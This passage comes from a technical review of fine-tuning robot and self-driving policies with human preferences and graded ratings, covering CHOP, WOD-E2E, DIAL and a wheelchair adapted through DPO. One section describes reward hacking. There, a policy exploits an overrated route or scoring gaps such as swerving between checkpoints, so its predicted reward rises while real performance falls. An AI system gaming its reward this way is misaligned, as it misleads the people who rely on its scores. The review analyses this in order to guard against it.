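| 0, 3.26, 3.93 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The order of the grades is the same in every row, so the robot would always choose the good route if there were no penalty. With the penalty, the numbers assigned to the grades determine how far the policy moves and even which route becomes the most common. The last row uses the logarithmic targets that Wu, White and colleagues set for 50-step segments. These targets put "acceptable" close to "good", so the robot gains little by switching from a familiar acceptable route to a rare good one.

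Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means nothing until the reward has a unit. A designer who assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 sets the unit by hand. White and colleagues' class formula doesn't set the unit, while the Bradley-Terry formula sets it based on how consistently people choose. If the nurse prefers one route to another three times out of four, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 3$, and with $\beta=1$ the odds of the robot choosing the first route over the other triple. If she always prefers the first route, the fitted gap can grow large enough to outweigh the penalty.

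### CHOP: paths the robot could have taken

Most navigation policies learn by copying recorded drives, including the driver's late reactions and clumsy turns. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) used SCAND, a set of recordings of people driving robots by remote control. They asked people whether the robot should have gone another way.

For each camera image, Seneviratne and colleagues drew four short paths. One was the recorded path, and two were copies of it turned left and right. For the fourth, an annotator said whether the robot should keep further left, further right or neither, and a program drew a longer or shorter path to match. Annotators then chose the safer or more appropriate path from each pair, considering obstacles, people nearby and progress towards the goal. Eight annotators took part, two for each scene.

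The labels are comparisons, but annotators could also answer "both bad" or "no preference". Seneviratne and colleagues dropped those answers. The reported total of 1,127,520 comparisons is exactly six for each of the 187,920 scenes, so it appears to include the dropped pairs. The annotators agreed on 79.3% of comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. With only two possible answers, that rate of agreement would give a kappa of about 0.6, so annotators probably used the other two answers often, and many pairs may have been dropped.

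### Copying the winner or learning a reward

CHOP-SFT, the simpler of two methods, picks the path that won the most comparisons in each scene and trains the policy to reproduce it. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the right answer. The loss is the squared distance between the policy's path and the winning path.

CHOP-RFT fine-tunes on a learned reward instead. A reward model receives the camera image and a path and learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. On new scenes it scored the preferred path higher in 83% of comparisons. The policy then changes to minimise

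$$-R(I,\tau_\theta)+\beta\,\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|p_k-p_k^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

where $I$ is the image, $\tau_\theta$ is the policy's path with points $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and $p_k^{\text{ref}}$ are the points that the base policy would choose.

The penalty is a squared distance because these policies output one path rather than probabilities for several. It plays the same role as the KL divergence. If each policy added normally distributed noise of the same fixed size to its points, the KL divergence between the two policies would be proportional to this squared distance.

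Suppose moving the whole path to the left raises the predicted reward by 0.6 per metre. The penalty for a shift of $x$ metres is $\beta x^2/2$, so the best shift is $0.6/\beta$ metres, or 30 centimetres with $\beta=2$. Doubling the reward per metre would double the best shift.

### What CHOP improved

Seneviratne and colleagues applied both methods to three pretrained navigation policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each policy on the recorded paths. In the first test, the policies proposed paths for recorded images from new drives, and laser scanner measurements showed how close each path came to an obstacle. A path counted as a near-collision if it came closer to an obstacle than the robot's width.

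| Policy | Fine-tuning | Near-collisions | Distance from the preferred path | Distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Recorded paths | 5,529 | 1.95 m | 2.16 m |
| GNM | CHOP-SFT | 2,219 | 0.81 m | 2.99 m |
| GNM | CHOP-RFT | 2,156 | 0.80 m | 3.03 m |
| ViNT | Recorded paths | 5,192 | 1.81 m | 2.25 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-SFT | 3,848 | 1.32 m | 2.51 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-RFT | 3,497 | 0.89 m | 2.60 m |
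| OmniVLA | Recorded paths | 2,453 | 0.63 m | 2.76 m |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-SFT | 897 | 0.32 m | 3.03 m |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-RFT | 845 | 0.31 m | 3.16 m |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the recorded path with the one people preferred. The learned reward reduced near-collisions by a further 3% to 9%. Its clearest advantage was with ViNT, whose paths ended up much closer to the preferred ones.

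The second test used a four-legged robot in three places where people walked towards it, with five runs for each combination of policy, training method and place. The robot reached its goal in 9 of 45 runs after training on recorded paths, 22 after CHOP-SFT and 25 after CHOP-RFT. The difference between the two CHOP methods could easily be chance. The robot averaged about 0.96 collisions or safety interventions per run after training on recorded paths, 0.53 after CHOP-SFT and 0.21 after CHOP-RFT. Nearly all of CHOP-RFT's advantage over CHOP-SFT on this measure came from the ViNT policy.

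Two entries in these results can't be right. In one location, OmniVLA with CHOP-RFT is listed as reaching the goal in 40% of its runs but completing only 20% of the route on average, when the average should be at least 40%. In another, GNM is listed as having 1.1 collisions per run over five runs, which would mean 5.5 collisions in total. Neither error affects the main finding that human labels improved on the recordings.

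### Where grades would enter

A reward model trained on grades could replace $R$ in CHOP-RFT without changing the rest of the objective. For each scene, annotators would grade each of the four paths once instead of making six comparisons. But on a three-point scale, at least two of the four paths must get the same grade, so the grades would not rank those paths against each other.

Grades would help most in scenes where every path is bad. In CHOP, such a scene produces only "both bad" answers, so all four paths tie with no wins. The tie rule described for CHOP-SFT then selects the fourth path, which was drawn to match the annotator's preferred side, and the policy would learn to copy a path that annotators had rejected. With four grades of 0, a program could leave the scene out or request new paths. CHOP-RFT would gain less because the four zeros don't show which way to move the path, though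 the reward model could learn from them that these paths are worse than good paths in similar scenes.

### Driving policies and ratings from 0 to 10

Researchers have already used graded ratings to adjust driving policies. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released ratings for rare and difficult situations that Waymo's cars had recorded, such as a flock of birds on the road. For each scene, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and rated each from 0 to 10.

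The instructions determined how far apart the grades were. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. By the basic deductions, a path with one near miss gets an 8, as does a path that brakes needlessly and wastes time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such labels depend on what raters are told, and here the instructions even set how much safety counted relative to efficiency.

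A new path gets its score from the rated paths it resembles. At normal speeds, it receives a rated path's full grade if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of that path after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside those limits the score falls quickly, so a path 1.5 metres to the side of one graded 9 gets only 2.8 points from it. The final score is the average of the scores from the best match at each of the two times. Any final score below 4 is raised to 4, so the policy gets the same score for matching a path graded 0 as for matching one graded 3.

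Rowe and colleagues used this score as the reward, with a reference penalty of $\beta=0.04$. This training raised their model's result on Waymo's test set from 7.91 to 7.99, which put the model first in Waymo's 2025 competition.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary base policy produces too little variety for ratings to be useful in choosing between its samples. The policy is trained on one recorded path per scene, so its samples are mostly small variations on the same manoeuvre. For four such policies, even the best of 128 samples scored below the human driver's 8.13. As the multiplication formula implies, grades can't promote a manoeuvre that the policy hardly ever tries.

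Their method, DIAL, first trains the policy to follow eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. The best of 128 samples then scored 9.14. In the second stage, the policy proposes two paths for each intention, and the algorithm compares each path's score $R_i$ with the other 15 in the same scene:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes paths with positive values more likely and the others less likely, with a reference penalty of $\beta=0.002$. This standardisation removes the unit of the grades and keeps their relative spacing, but it also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 produce the same values as 4, 6 and 8, so a scene with three nearly equal paths affects the policy as strongly as one with a dangerous path.

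DIAL raised the average score on 100 held-out scenes from 7.70 to 8.21. Lu and colleagues also adjusted four other driving models with the ratings, and those gained between 0.04 and 0.32. The 8.21 is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same 100 scenes to choose the best training checkpoint. No car drove during these tests, so they don't show how a policy would recover from its own mistakes.

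### When the policy exploits the reward

Training a policy on a learned reward favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model overrates. An overestimate of $e$ multiplies a route's odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$, so the same error raises those odds more when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose the base policy takes a fourth route 1% of the time and the bad route 59%. The fourth route is also bad, but the reward model gives it a 4 because its training data included few such rides.

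| Policy | Share of rides on the fourth route | Average predicted reward | Average true grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted with $\beta=1$ | 20% | 1.66 | 0.85 |
| Adjusted with $\beta=0.5$ | 78% | 3.48 | 0.34 |

With the weaker penalty, the predicted reward more than doubles, but the robot performs worse than it did before the adjustment. A person would have to grade new rides to detect this, because the predicted reward doesn't show it.

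Lu and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a version of their policy on one predicted intention per scene. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on the other scenes fell. They call this reward hacking, although it could also be ordinary overfitting to a few hundred scenes. DIAL's scores also rose more on its training scenes. If its score for all 438 scenes is a simple average, the training scenes gained about 1.5 points, nearly three times the gain on the others.

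They also looked for weaknesses in the reward itself. The standard score checks a path only after three and five seconds, so a car could swerve in between without losing points. Checking every second closes that gap, but on its own it lowered the peak score slightly, from 7.99 to 7.97. The check may still help, because the final evaluation has the same gap and wouldn't penalise a swerve either.

The second weakness is that the best-match rule lets a policy learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to imitate. Lu and colleagues replaced the best match with a weighted sum over the three rated paths, weighting a path with grade $y$ in proportion to $e^{\tau y}$. The exponential changes the spacing of the grades. The table shows the score for following one of three widely separated paths graded 9, 6 and 3, before any minimum applies.

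| Rule, checking every second | Path graded 9 | Path graded 6 | Path graded 3 | Peak score on other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.97 |
| Equal weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7.83 |
| $\tau=0.3$ | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 8.21 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 7.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 8.10 |
| $\tau=1$ | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 8.13 |

The first two rules space the grades evenly, and the others put the top grade far above the rest. The uneven rules did better, which suggests that spacing matters in practice as well as in the formula. The evidence is limited because Lu and colleagues report one result per rule, and the rules also differ when rated paths overlap.

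A more accurate reward model leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues adjusted pretrained robot policies in simulation, the accuracy of the reward model on new episodes correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the resulting policy. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, points out that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward is faithful, because exploration and the design of the policy also affect the result. An independent measurement is more convincing, and CHOP's laser scanner provided one, because the reward model never received the scanner's data.

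### Fitting a policy to one user

A robot's passenger can correct it without grading its behaviour. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an electric wheelchair that drives itself along pavements and lets the user take over with a joystick. They first trained its policy on 170 hours of delivery-robot recordings and 3.2 hours of wheelchair driving. They then adjusted the policy to one user with that person's 1,117 takeovers, which lasted 29 minutes in total.

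A takeover is like a grade of "bad" followed by a demonstration, but it comes late, as a trainer's button presses do. Huang and colleagues therefore draw a smooth curve from the wheelchair's position up to four seconds before each takeover to the path the user should have had. This gives a preferred path $x^+$ to compare with the policy's planned path $x^-$.

They adjust the policy without a separate reward model, using a method called Direct Preference Optimization. Rearranging the solution of the standard objective gives

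$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

so the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, and the unknown $Z$ cancels. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log F\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_0(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_0(x^-)}\right)$$

where $F$ is the logistic function. It starts at 0.69. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 0.22 once the preferred path has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely.

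With a single grade, $Z$ doesn't cancel, so methods that use good-or-bad labels need another point of comparison. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) labels driving as bad if a person takes over within the next six seconds and lowers that path's score relative to an average over the alternatives. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also learns from desirable and undesirable actions and resets its reference policy to the current policy at the start of each deployment round.

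On a 1.6-kilometre route, the adjusted wheelchair needed 28 takeovers, compared with 55 under the earlier policy. Most of the reduction was in corrections to the left, which fell from 38 to 15, so the adjustment may mainly have fixed a tendency to drift right. These figures come from one recorded drive per policy. On a different route of 1.9 kilometres, the adjusted policy needed 80 takeovers, or one every 24 metres. Huang and colleagues also note that the training treats every takeover as a preference, although some corrected equipment faults, and that only one person tested the wheelchair.

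A separate policy for every user may be impractical if each one needs safety approval. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead sort users into a few groups, each with its own reward model. The algorithm assigns each user to the model that best fits their good-or-bad labels, refits the models and repeats. In tests with 30 simulated users who gave 50 or 100 labels each, three or five shared policies served users better than one policy for everyone or one for each person. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained these policies from recorded data without a base policy. A reference penalty handles scarce labels differently, by keeping the robot's behaviour close to the original for users who have given little feedback.
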